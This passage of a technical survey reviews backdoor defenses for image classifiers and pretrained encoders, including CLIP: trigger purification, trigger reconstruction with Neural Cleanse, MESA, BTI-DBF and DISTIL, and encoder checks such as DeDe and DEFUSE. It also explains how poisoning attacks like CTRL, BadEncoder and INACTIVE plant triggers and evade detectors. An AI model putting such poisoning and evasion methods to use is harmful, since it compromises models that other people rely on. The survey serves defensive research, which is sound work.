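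Yang and colleagues tested three attacks with natural-looking triggers on CIFAR-10. One adds a window-like reflection, and another changes the style of the whole picture. SampDetox lowered the ASR of both to 2% or less. The third, a composite attack, is triggered by a combination of two natural images. Its ASR fell only from 90.2% to 37.3%, with a PA of 38.5%. To explain the difference, Yang and colleagues measured how much noise the first two triggers survive, and found it was so little that a partly restored reflection no longer worked. To get past SampDetox, a trigger has to look natural enough for the generator to restore it and also survive noise, and a clearly visible object can do both.

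Februus and BDMAE are less exposed to this problem because they look for the region that decides the prediction, whether or not it looks strange. BDMAE does this with its label score, though its image score still depends on strangeness. Februus removed flowers, flags and tattoos, and BDMAE kept the ASR of small icons on faces at about 2%. But those objects were small, and the researchers pasted them into the image files. Sunglasses cover the eyes, so a purifier that removes them has to generate the part of the face that a recognition system may need most. Even Shi and colleagues' PhysicalBA attack uses a digital patch whose position and appearance vary. None of these tests used photographs of a real object worn or placed in the scene, so we don't know how well purification works against the sunglasses attack.

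### Choosing the settings and noticing failure

A user who has labeled images can measure how much each noise level reduces accuracy, but not whether it removes an unknown trigger. To estimate that, the user can train a small classifier with several known backdoors on the same kind of images and test the purifier on it. Once the ASR stops falling, as it did after 20 steps on CIFAR-10, more noise only lowers accuracy. Noise schedules differ between diffusion models, so noise levels should be compared by the size of the noise, $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, rather than by step count.

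For ZIP, the transformation matters as much as the noise. On ImageNette, blocks of 4×4 pixels were the best compromise across the three attacks. With 2×2 blocks, the overlay attack still had an ASR of 26.1%, and 8×8 blocks lowered ACC by another 10 to 11 points. Grayscale alone left the overlay attack's ASR at 99.4%.

The generator should come from the same domain as the images. Yang and colleagues showed this with photographs of 100 celebrities and a BadNets trigger:

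| Diffusion model trained on | ACC (%) | PA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.4 | 1.3 | 99.3 |
| The same set of faces | 92.1 | 91.7 | 1.4 |
| Other faces from the same collection | 90.3 | 89.7 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | 55.5 | 52.1 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, then fine-tuned on faces | 88.6 | 89.3 | 1.5 |

The ASR is about the same with all four models, so a user who looked only at that column would not notice that the ImageNet model causes the classifier to mislabel nearly half of ordinary faces. A downloaded generator could also contain a backdoor.

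In daily use nobody knows the true classes, so the user has to record indirect signs that purification is failing. If the number of queries allows it, the log should contain the prediction for each image before and after purification. Repeated changes away from one class suggest that someone is using a trigger and that the purifier is removing it. If the trigger survives, both predictions are the target class and the pair looks normal. The user can detect such failures by running a random sample of images through a second purifier that works differently, such as BDMAE alongside ZIP, and recording how often the two disagree and on which classes. An unexplained rise in the share of images assigned to one class is another warning. Running a fixed set of labeled clean images through the purifier every week would show when the generator no longer suits the incoming images. The user should also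 keep the original images, the settings and the random seed, because the noise differs from run to run and a failure may otherwise be impossible to reproduce.

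## Generating candidate triggers to test and repair a trained model

A defender who has a classifier's weights can try to remove the backdoor permanently instead of purifying every image. The defender first has to reconstruct something that works like the trigger. Making a normal network classify frogs, trucks and ships all as airplanes takes a large change to the images, but in the backdoored CIFAR-10 network a tiny square is enough. The defender therefore searches, class by class, for the smallest change that sends nearly every image to that class, and suspects any class that needs an unusually small one.

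### Searching for one small trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote this search as an optimization problem. A candidate trigger has a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a color for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For each class $t$, the defender takes a set of clean images $x$ and solves

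$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\; t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The loss $\ell$ is low when the classifier $f$ puts the altered images in class $t$, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The search adjusts the weight $\lambda$ so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

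Neural Cleanse then compares the mask sizes. It computes each class's score by dividing the distance between its mask size and the median size by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. It flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its score exceeds 2. Suppose the median mask covers 90 pixels and the median distance is 12. If the airplane mask covers 5 pixels, its score is 85/17.8, or 4.8, and the test flags the class. If the attacker uses a larger trigger and the airplane mask covers 60 pixels, the score is 1.7 and the test does not flag the class.

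In tests on six backdoored networks for digits, German traffic signs and faces, all six scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2. On a network that recognizes 1,283 people, the test also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. In an outside test reported in *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020), Neural Cleanse detected only about 18% of a large set of backdoored digit classifiers built with varied triggers and training settings.

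To repair a network, the defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the network. Wang, Yao and colleagues needed only one epoch, usually on a tenth of the training data with the trigger on a fifth of those images. This lowered the original trigger's attack success rate to between 0% and 6.7%. In the four networks with BadNets backdoors, fine-tuning on clean images alone left that rate above 93%.

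The other two networks were backdoored using triggers designed to excite chosen neurons. Their reconstructed triggers were less than a fifth the size of the originals and lay in a different part of the image. In one of these networks, the researchers used the reconstructed trigger to choose which neurons to remove. This reduced the reconstructed trigger's ASR to 10.1%, but the original trigger's ASR was still 87.3%. A defender who tested the repair with the reconstructed trigger would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

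### Modeling a whole set of triggers

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, studied why a reconstructed trigger can differ so much from the real one. They backdoored a CIFAR-10 network with a single 3×3 trigger and repeated the search for it from different random starting points. The recovered triggers varied widely but formed a continuous set, and many worked better than the attacker's. The network had evidently generalized from the one pattern it was trained on. After training on a checkerboard, for example, it also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to patterns in between. Retraining on one of these patterns may leave the network sensitive to the others.

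A generative model can cover the whole set, but the usual ways of training one need examples, and the defender has no triggers to show it. The defender can, however, test any candidate by putting it on clean images and running the network. Qiao and colleagues train a generator $G$ that turns random noise $z$ into a trigger, with the loss

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \beta - F(G(z))\big) - \alpha\,\hat{I}$$

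Here $F$ is the average probability that the network assigns to the suspected class when the trigger is present. With $\beta = 0.8$, a trigger with $F = 0.6$ adds 0.2 to the loss, while triggers with $F = 0.85$ and $F = 0.99$ add nothing. The loss therefore does not favor stronger triggers once $F$ reaches $\beta$, and the second term rewards variety.

The term $\hat{I}$ estimates the entropy of the generator's output. Each trigger depends only on the input noise, so more varied triggers carry more information about the noise that produced them. A second network measures this information by learning to distinguish matching pairs of trigger and noise from mismatched ones. If the generator always produced the same trigger, the pairs would be indistinguishable and the estimate would be zero. If the weight $\alpha$ is too low, the generator settles on a few triggers, and if it is too high, the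 generator produces many that don't work.

The full method, the *max-entropy staircase approximator* (MESA), trains one generator for each of several thresholds $\beta$. Each generator learns to cover the set of triggers whose success probability exceeds its threshold. A trigger with a success probability of 0.85 belongs to the sets for 0.5 and 0.8 but not to the set for 0.9. With $N$ evenly spaced thresholds, and generators that cover their sets evenly, the share of sets that contain a trigger gives its success probability to within $1/N$. Qiao and colleagues used three thresholds, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, which are too few for an accurate approximation, but the repair only requires that the generated triggers cover the original.

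The MESA experiments covered all 512 black-and-white 3×3 trigger patterns, which reduce to 51 after leaving out rotations, reflections and inversions. Each attack poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and put the trigger at a random position. The defense ran MESA on all ten classes to find the target class. In all 51 cases, the generated triggers had an average attack success rate (ASR) above 94.3% for the true target and below 5.8% for every other class. The defense then fine-tuned each network for ten epochs, with newly generated triggers added to 1% of the images and those images labeled correctly.

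| Triggers used for the repair | Average ASR afterward (%) | Worst ASR afterward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| One reconstructed trigger | – | over 51 |
| MESA, $\beta = 0.9$ | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| The attacker's own trigger | 2.4 | – |

A defender couldn't know that 0.9 was the best threshold, since finding out requires the original trigger. But each of the three thresholds, and an equal mixture of them, kept the attack success rate below 9.1% without reducing accuracy on clean images.

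The single-trigger baseline was a simplified search that ran only once, and repeating the search and repair might have narrowed the gap with MESA. When Wang, Yao and colleagues gave one class nine separate triggers, one round removed only one of them, but three rounds brought the success rates of all nine below 5%. MESA was also tested under favorable conditions. The defender had 8,000 clean images for the search and repair, and knew the trigger's size and shape, so the generator had to produce only 27 numbers.

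### Working without clean images

A buyer may have no clean images at all. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, make substitutes by *model inversion*, which adjusts an input until the classifier confidently assigns it to a chosen class. The resulting images need not look natural. They then train a single *conditional generator*, which takes random noise and a class and returns a trigger for that class. Its loss has three parts:

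- The first is low when the classifier puts the altered image in the chosen class.
- The second, borrowed from GANs, is supposed to keep the altered image indistinguishable from the original. DeepInspect trains no separate discriminator, however, and uses the suspect classifier instead.
- The third penalizes triggers whose total change exceeds a limit.

DeepInspect flags a class if its triggers are unusually small, using an outlier test much like Neural Cleanse's. It made no mistakes in ten runs on each of five backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The researchers call the method black-box because it needs only the classifier's confidence scores. But they describe model inversion as gradient descent, and a defender without the weights would have to estimate those gradients from many queries.

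To repair the model, DeepInspect adds generated triggers to 15% of the substitute images and fine-tunes for ten epochs. The table compares its results with those of Neural Cleanse, which used real clean images. Where the two papers report slightly different initial rates, the table lists both, with Neural Cleanse's first.

| Data | Trigger | ASR before (%) | After Neural Cleanse (%) | After DeepInspect (%) |
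|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4×4 square | 99.9 / 100 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| German traffic signs | 4×4 square | 97.4 / 98.9 | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| YouTube faces | 5×5 square | 97.2 | 6.7 | – |
| PubFig faces | 24×24 square | 97.0 | 6.1 | – |
| ImageNet | 40×40 pixels | 98.3 | – | 9.4 |
| VGG faces | Square, 7% of the image | 99.9 | 3.7 | 9.7 |
| VGG faces | Watermark, 7% of the image | 97.6 / 97.4 | 0.0 | 8.9 |

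Chen, Fu and colleagues write that real clean images would lower their rates to about 3%. In their own comparison, which ran Neural Cleanse on the substitute images, DeepInspect detected traffic-sign backdoors triggered by squares of every size they tried, while Neural Cleanse missed those of 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 pixels. When both methods had clean data, they detected backdoors about equally well.

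Using one generator for all classes saves time when there are many classes. DeepInspect was slower than Neural Cleanse on ten digit classes but 9.7 times as fast on 2,622 face classes. Even so, *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), by members of the group that developed DeepInspect, gives its running time on large models as its drawback.

### Warps, overlays and triggers that change with the image

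All these methods suit small, fixed patches because one mask and one pattern can reproduce such a trigger exactly. A 2×2 square needs a mask of size 4. A cartoon overlay at a mixing ratio of 0.1 needs a mask value of 0.1 at each of the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, which gives a mask of size 102. That would not stand out in the example with a median of 90, although the search may find a smaller pattern that also activates the backdoor. A warp moves pixels, so the color changes depend on the image and no single pattern can reproduce them. The same is true of ISSBA and of the *input-aware* attack, also by Nguyen and Tran, which computes a new trigger for each image.

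Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, use a generator that can alter each image differently instead of a fixed trigger pattern. Their method, BTI-DBF, first uses clean images to learn a mask over the network's features, meant to separate those that are enough to classify the images correctly from those that lead to wrong answers. It then trains the generator to keep the first group of features the same and change the second as much as possible, while keeping the pixel changes small. Because the generator takes the whole image as input, it can warp one picture and recolor another. The method doesn't need a separate search for each class, and training takes about a minute on CIFAR-10.

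With 5% of the training images as clean data, BTI-DBF identified the target class in at least 98% of trials for all six attacks tested. Neural Cleanse identified it in 16% of trials for WaNet and 18% for the input-aware attack, compared with 10% for guessing. *UNICORN* (2023), an earlier method that also searches outside pixel space, reached 86% for WaNet but only 18% for the input-aware attack.

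Xu, Huang and colleagues repaired the network by fine-tuning it on the generated images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell to 0.9% for WaNet, 1.2% for the input-aware attack and 7.9% for Blend, and accuracy fell by between 0.8 and 4.2 points. The defender has to retrain the generator as the network changes. With a single round, Blend kept an ASR of 31.8%. Two adaptive attacks, Adap-Blend and a version of BadNets designed against the feature mask, ended below 2%. (The researchers also trained a second generator to undo the first one's changes, as a purifier for use at test time.)

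Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *BAN* that BTI-DBF can miss plain BadNets attacks, whose features differ little from clean ones, because nothing limits the size of its feature mask. The mask can grow until it includes every feature and leaves none for the backdoor. They fixed this by penalizing the mask's size. Their detector also perturbs the network's weights, which pushes a backdoored network's predictions toward the target class. Its average detection rate was about 10% higher than BTI-DBF's.

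### Guiding a diffusion model toward the trigger

A search over pixels can also succeed for the wrong reason. Even clean networks are vulnerable to finely tuned disturbances, so the search may return one of these instead of a trigger and raise a false alarm. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, restrict the search with a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures. It starts from noise, and at each of 50 denoising steps they push the picture $x$ in the direction

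$$\nabla_x \log \frac{f(t \mid x)}{f(s \mid x)}$$

which makes the suspected target class $t$ more likely and a source class $s$ less likely. They also add random noise at every step, because finely tuned disturbances rarely survive it. They then add the finished picture to held-out images of class $s$ and measure how far the predictions move toward $t$. The method's description as data-free therefore covers only the reconstruction.

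The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The two middle columns give the share of trials in which Xu, Huang and colleagues found the right target class in a backdoored network. The last three give Mirzaei and colleagues' accuracy at telling backdoored networks from clean ones. This second task is harder because a search can also find a "trigger" in a clean network.

| Attack | Right class, Neural Cleanse (%) | Right class, BTI-DBF (%) | Backdoored or clean, Neural Cleanse (%) | Backdoored or clean, BTI-DBF (%) | Backdoored or clean, DISTIL (%) |
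|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 94.9 |
| Blend | 100 | 100 | 65.2 | 85.7 | 93.4 |
| LC | 100 | 100 | 62.8 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| WaNet | 16 | 100 | 63.7 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Input-aware | 18 | 100 | 58.1 | 79.2 | 93.2 |
| BPP | 16 | 98 | 62.5 | 76.4 | 88.7 |

DISTIL improves most on the input-aware attack and is slightly behind BTI-DBF on WaNet and LC. Repairing networks with DISTIL's triggers lowered the average ASR over ten attacks to 8.6%, compared with 10.5% for BTI-DBF's triggers and 25.5% for Neural Cleanse's. The networks repaired with DISTIL's triggers averaged 88% accuracy, so ordinary mistakes would account for only about 1.3 percentage points of the 8.6% if they were spread evenly over the classes.

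The diffusion model accounts for much of the gain. On networks from TrojAI, a U.S. government program that tests backdoor detectors, replacing it with a direct search over pixels lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points, while leaving out the added noise lowered it by only 1 to 4. Searching every pair of classes is slow, because 43 classes of German traffic signs make 1,806 source-target pairs. A faster version tries one source class per target. Mirzaei and colleagues write that this version loses no accuracy, but it lost 2 to 6 points in their tests.

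Older methods sometimes outperform newer ones on simple triggers. K-Arm, a 2021 method that divides its search time among the most promising classes, beat DISTIL in three of six TrojAI rounds, scoring 91.3% to DISTIL's 83.1% in the first. Most triggers in those rounds were patches. In the last round, K-Arm fell to 61.7%, while DISTIL scored 80.4%.

According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), trigger reconstruction works well in settings that cover more than half of the program's datasets. It works less well on complex or adaptive triggers, several triggers for one class, and triggers that resemble ordinary image content. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports such a case for its clean-label attack, which adds a faint pattern over the whole image. Although BTI-DBF had 5% of the clean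 data, the network classified the images BTI-DBF generated almost evenly across the classes, on both CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet classes, so the defender had no target class to investigate.

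## Checking that the encoder or generator is not itself backdoored

DBD, GSSD and VIBE all start from an encoder, and purifiers depend on a generator. If an attacker has already backdoored that model, the defense relies on a compromised component. The attacker can add altered images to the unlabeled data the defender uses to train an encoder, or tamper with a finished encoder and publish it for download. A defender who trained the encoder still has the images and can search them, but one who downloaded it usually has only the weights.

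### Poisoning images that have no labels

In the running CIFAR-10 example, the attacker stamps a square on frogs and trucks, and only the false labels connect the square with airplanes. An attacker who expects training without labels can stamp airplanes instead. Saha and colleagues did this in 2022 by pasting a small patch at random positions on images of the target class. The encoder can learn the patch as a feature of airplanes and so represent a frog with the patch much like an airplane.

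Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, explained this with a simple model. Suppose the features of a stamped airplane are a mixture of the airplane's features $f(x)$ and the trigger's features $f(r)$, with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Contrastive training makes two augmented copies of the stamped picture $x_*$ more similar. With a plus sign for the second copy, their similarity is

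$$f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\big]$$

The bracketed term grows only if the trigger's features come to resemble the airplane's, so training pushes the two together. With $\alpha = 0.3$, this term can add up to 0.42 to the similarity. The model is rough, because SimCLR compares only the directions of vectors, and two identical mixtures already point the same way whether or not the trigger's features resemble the airplane's. Cropping is probably why training still brings the features together. One copy may show mostly fuselage and the other mostly sky with the trigger, and training pulls the two closer.

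The trigger has to survive the cropping and recoloring. CTRL, an attack designed by Li, Pang and colleagues, strengthens two frequencies in an image's color channels. This lays a faint repeating pattern over the whole picture, so every crop contains some of it. The attacker can double the pattern's strength at test time.

They compared CTRL with the patch attack at a poisoning rate of 1%. The ranges cover three self-supervised methods: SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam.

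| Trigger | ASR, CIFAR-10 (%) | ASR, CIFAR-100 (%) | ASR, ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, random position | 33–53 | 4–6 | 6–10 |
| Patch, fixed corner | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| CTRL | 62–85 | 42–84 | 20–39 |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two, so the patch in the corner had no effect, presumably because crops often cut it off. In the abstract, CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 is 99% or more, well above the figures in this comparison. The 1% poisoning rate is also demanding on CIFAR-100, where it amounts to 500 images, as many as the target class contains.

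An attack's success also depends on the setup. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) repeated the patch attack on ImageNet-100 with larger images, 650 of them poisoned, and reached an ASR of 51.2% with SimSiam. Li, Pang and colleagues had measured 5.5% with the same method on 64×64-pixel images.

Models such as CLIP learn from captions, which serve as labels. An attacker can put the trigger on any picture and write a caption that names the target class. Chen, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 50,000 captioned images, 500 of which had the trigger and a caption about bananas. The attack success rate was 95.2%.

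### Tampering with a finished encoder

BadEncoder, which Jia, Liu and Gong published in 2022, needs no access to the original training data. The attacker takes a clean encoder $F$, some unlabeled images $x$ and a few reference images $r$ of the target class, and fine-tunes a copy $F'$ to raise three similarities:

$$s\big(F'(x \oplus t),\, F'(r)\big) + s\big(F'(r),\, F(r)\big) + s\big(F'(x),\, F(x)\big)$$

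Here $x \oplus t$ is an image with the trigger. Raising its similarity to the reference images moves the features of a triggered frog into the region occupied by airplanes. The other two terms keep the features of ordinary images where they were, so the encoder works as well as before. A customer then trains a classifier on correct labels, and it learns to label this region "airplane". *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) reports that BadEncoder had an ASR of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 although all the customer's labeled data were clean.

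The original attack uses a visible patch. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (CVPR 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that invisible triggers borrowed from attacks on ordinary classifiers mostly fail when they replace the patch. They trained encoders on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, another small photo collection, and used each encoder to build classifiers for three other datasets. The average ASR was 10.9% for WaNet's warp, 21% and 26% for two photo filters, and 29% for CTRL's pattern.

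Zhang and colleagues trace this weakness to an overlap between triggered and augmented images. A perfectly trained encoder gives an image the same features before and after any augmentation used in its training. If the trigger is one of those augmentations, a frog image has the same features with or without it, so the trigger cannot create a backdoor. Real encoders also learn to ignore changes that resemble the augmentations. In a test with a SimCLR encoder, a network could hardly distinguish images with WaNet's warp from augmented ones.

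Their own attack, INACTIVE, trains a second network to produce a trigger that keeps the altered image close to the original but makes its hue, saturation and brightness differ from those of augmented copies. INACTIVE averaged an attack success rate of 99.1% on the same six combinations, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. It also reached 98.7% on an ImageNet encoder from Google, compared with 11% for ISSBA. However, the overlap does not protect encoders from every attack. DRUPE, a relative of BadEncoder that uses a visible patch, averaged 96.9%.

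Older detectors missed INACTIVE almost completely. Beatrix, which looks for abnormal features, caught 499 of 500 images with BadEncoder's trigger on a CIFAR-10 encoder, but none of 500 with INACTIVE's. It also raised 24 false alarms on 500 clean images. DECREE searches for a small patch that sends all images to one region of feature space, and flags an encoder if the patch's measured size is less than 0.1 of the image. For INACTIVE's encoders, the measured size was between 0.15 and 0.39, so DECREE did not flag them.

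### Removing the labels is not enough

Removing the labels breaks the link between trigger and target class in BadNets and similar attacks, but not when the attacker puts the trigger only on images that really belong to the target class. In that case, much of the remaining protection comes from augmentation, which CTRL and INACTIVE are both designed to evade. Zhang and colleagues' results also bear on the earlier question of whether DBD's encoder stays clean because the labels are missing or because the triggers are damaged. They suggest that the damage matters a good deal for faint triggers.

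DBD and VIBE both train their encoders on the suspect images, so CTRL can backdoor the encoders before either method checks the labels. Sabolić and colleagues acknowledge that VIBE protects less well against CTRL. VIBE infers true labels from the encoder's features, which helps little if the encoder already places a frog image containing the trigger among the airplanes. DBD should struggle too, since its loss ranking already fails against clean-label attacks such as SIG.

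Trusted labels for the final classifier help to a varying degree. Hou and colleagues trained classifiers on backdoored encoders, once with clean labeled data and once with triggers on 1% of them:

| Attack on the encoder | ASR, 1% of labeled data poisoned (%) | ASR, clean labeled data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 100 | 99.9 |
| DRUPE | 100 | 96.3 |
| CTRL | 95.4 | 63.8 |
| Poisoned captions (CLIP) | 100 | 98.4 |
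| BadCLIP (CLIP) | 98.3 | 11.7 |

BadCLIP, an attack with a finely computed noise trigger, depends heavily on poisoned labeled data. BadEncoder hardly needs them at all.

### Searching the unlabeled images

A defender who still has the training images can look for the poisoned ones and retrain without them. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) presents PatchSearch, which does this without labels or trusted images but assumes that the trigger is a patch.

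1. Train an encoder on the suspect images and sort their features into 1,000 clusters.
2. For a given image, compute a heatmap of the regions that place it in its cluster, and cut out the hottest square of 60×60 pixels. This is the GradCAM tool that Februus uses, with clusters in place of classes.
3. Paste the square onto 1,000 other images and count how many move to the same cluster. A piece of airplane wing should move few of them, and a trigger should move many.
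4. Score two images from every cluster, drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until no clusters remain. In the experiments this meant scoring about 6% of the images.
5. Paste the 20 most suspicious squares onto training images, teach a small classifier to recognize them, and remove every image that it flags.

On ImageNet-100, with 0.5% or 1% of about 127,000 images poisoned, PatchSearch found 98% to 99% of the poisoned images. Only 48% to 60% of the images it removed were poisoned, so it also removed roughly 500 to 1,100 clean images, less than 1% of the total. In one setting, accuracy on triggered images rose from 38.2% to 63.7%, compared with 64.6% for an encoder trained on clean data.

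PatchSearch requires training an encoder twice, and it works only if the first encoder has learned the backdoor well. One combination of network and training method learned it too weakly, so Tejankar and colleagues cleaned the data with a vision transformer instead. They recommend searching with a model that is easy to attack, even if the final model is of another kind. They also found that pasting pieces of pictures into one another during training (*i*-CutMix) weakens the backdoor, and that combining this with PatchSearch works better than either alone.

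PoisonCAM, by Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), also starts from clusters but covers regions instead of pasting them. If covering a region moves the picture to another cluster, that region probably holds the trigger. Both methods search for a local trigger, so neither is a natural choice against CTRL, whose pattern fills the whole picture.

### Decoding the features back into a picture

A defender without the training data can still examine each incoming image. A backdoored encoder has to give an image of a frog with the trigger the features of something else, and the defender can detect this mismatch if they can tell what the features represent.

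Hou and colleagues' DeDe trains a decoder to redraw a picture from its feature vector and a few patches, with 90% of the picture hidden. At test time DeDe hides 99%, so the decoder has to rely on the features. If a trigger makes the encoder give a cat picture an airplane's features, the decoder might draw a cat-colored airplane or nonsense. DeDe flags the picture if the pixel error is large. The decoder can train on unlabeled pictures from a different collection, and Hou and colleagues allow for up to 1% of them to be poisoned. Training on 50,000 small images took 71 minutes on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

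DEFUSE replaces the decoder with Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, and asks whether two pictures show the same thing, whatever their pixels:

1. Fine-tune the generator so that it draws from the suspect encoder's features instead of a written prompt. A small layer turns the feature vector into four inputs of the kind the generator normally gets from text. Only this layer and the parts that read such inputs are trained, in one pass over images from 900 ImageNet classes.
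2. Encode an incoming image and let the generator draw a picture from the features.
3. Compare the drawing with the original using a trusted reference encoder, DINOv2.

The score for an image $x$ is the cosine similarity

$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(G(f(x)))\big)$$

where $f$ is the suspect encoder, $G$ the generator and $\phi$ DINOv2. If the encoder gives a triggered frog the features of a banana, the generator draws a banana and the score is low. For a clean frog it draws some other frog, perhaps in a different pose, and the score stays high. Pixel error would punish the different pose. For BadEncoder, it separated triggered from clean images with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 for DINOv2 similarity.

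Both groups of researchers tested DeDe and got very different results. Each cell in the table gives the share of triggered images detected and the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Attack | DeDe, tested by Hou and colleagues (%) | DeDe, tested by Chen, Gui and colleagues (%) | DEFUSE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93 / 7 | 69 / 44 | 93 / 17 |
| DRUPE | 98 / 2 | 38 / 13 | 80 / 15 |
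| CTRL | 87 / 13 | 96 / 94 | 76 / 23 |
| Poisoned captions (CLIP) | 100 / 0 | 85 / 69 | 98 / 8 |
| BadCLIP (CLIP) | 85 / 15 | 80 / 75 | 92 / 19 |

The false alarms in the last two columns are calculated from the published precision, assuming that half of the test images carried a trigger. Useless detectors had a precision of about 0.5 in the same tests, which fits that assumption.

Chen, Gui and colleagues attribute DeDe's poor results to their larger images, which were 224×224 pixels instead of 64×64. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues also used 224×224 images in their CLIP tests and detected the poisoned-caption attack perfectly. The visible patches may also be a cause, since they let the decoder redraw the picture without relying on the features. On small traffic signs, Chen, Gui and colleagues found that DeDe's detection score dropped to 0.82 for a tiny trigger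 that still worked 96% of the time.

Hou and colleagues' figures also somewhat overstate DeDe's performance. In each row, the two percentages add up to 100, so the threshold flagged exactly half of the images. Half of the images did carry a trigger, but a defender would not know that proportion. Hou and colleagues also adjusted DeDe for CTRL by changing how much of the picture it hides and adding random features to the decoder's training.

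False alarms matter more when triggers are rare. Hou and colleagues repeated their test with triggers on 1% of 10,000 images. For CTRL, DeDe found 90 of the 100 triggered images and wrongly flagged about 1,900 clean ones, so about one in 22 flagged images had a trigger.

DEFUSE has the same problem. With 1% of the data poisoned, Chen, Gui and colleagues let each defense remove up to a tenth of the images, then measured the attack on what remained:

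| Attack | ASR, no defense (%) | Poisoned images found by DEFUSE (%) | ASR after removal (%) | ASR, with extra classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (Saha and colleagues) | 51.2 | 43.8 | 49.1 | 0.1 |
| BadEncoder | 84.1 | 39.4 | 87.9 | 0.1 |
| Poisoned captions (CLIP) | 95.2 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| BadCLIP (CLIP) | 88.9 | 73.4 | 73.1 | 0.0 |

DEFUSE alone stopped only one of the four attacks. The last column shows the results after adding a classifier trained, with the help of 10,000 clean images, to recognize poisoned ones. This raised the share of poisoned images found to at least 99.8% in every case. The idea comes from PatchSearch, whose own version needs no clean images. As with GSSD's relabeling, finding only some of the poisoned images at first can be enough, but the later step here requires clean images that many defenders lack.

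DEFUSE held up reasonably well in other tests. Poisoning up to 30,000 images, about 3% of the generator's fine-tuning data, made little difference. A generator tuned on ImageNet also worked for other kinds of images, finding 87% of triggers on chest X-rays with 17% false alarms, and 80% on one set of aerial photographs with 2% false alarms. An attacker who knew the whole pipeline and added computed noise to the images lowered the detection score to 0.78. Adding random noise before the check brought it back to 0.90, though this test used only 50 images.

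The best threshold varies by dataset. Chen, Gui and colleagues propose estimating it from the average similarity between originals and drawings, using a linear formula that accounts for 67% of the variation. Each check runs a large generator for about 20 steps, which takes far more computation than encoding the image. The drawings differ too much from the originals to replace them. When the researchers classified purified versions instead, the ASR was at most 8%, but only 22% to 28% of triggered images were classified correctly.

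### Comparing the encoder with others

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder's features directly with those of trusted encoders. The name comes from the Platonic representation hypothesis that large models trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways. If DINOv2 and SigLIP2 (a model trained on captioned images) both place a picture among frogs but the suspect encoder places it among airplanes, someone has probably tampered with the suspect encoder.

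The features can't be compared as they are, because each encoder has its own coordinates and even its own number of them. The defense therefore trains a network that takes one feature vector from the suspect encoder and one from each of $K$ trusted encoders, and turns them into vectors $h_s$ and $h_1, \dots, h_K$ in a common space. It measures their agreement by

$$-E = \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s, h_k) + \beta$$

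The energy $E$ is low when the encoders agree. The network learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ along with its other parameters by training to distinguish matched sets, whose features all come from one picture, from mismatched sets, whose features come from different pictures. The probability of a match is $1/(1+e^{E})$. If $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = -5$, an average cosine of 0.9 gives a probability of 98%, and one of 0.1 gives 2%. Training requires neither labels nor examples of any attack.

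A second version of the network repairs the features instead of raising an alarm. It learns to recover clean features $z_s$ after the defender has added noise of size $\sigma$, with the trusted features $z_1, \dots, z_K$ as a guide:

$$\big\| D(z_s + \sigma\epsilon,\; z_1, \dots, z_K,\; \sigma) - z_s \big\|^2$$

This is the training task of a diffusion model, applied to feature vectors instead of images. At test time, the network moves a suspicious vector in about 20 steps toward values that fit the trusted encoders. The triggered frog image gets features that the suspect encoder would plausibly have given to a clean frog image, so any classifier already built on that encoder can use them.

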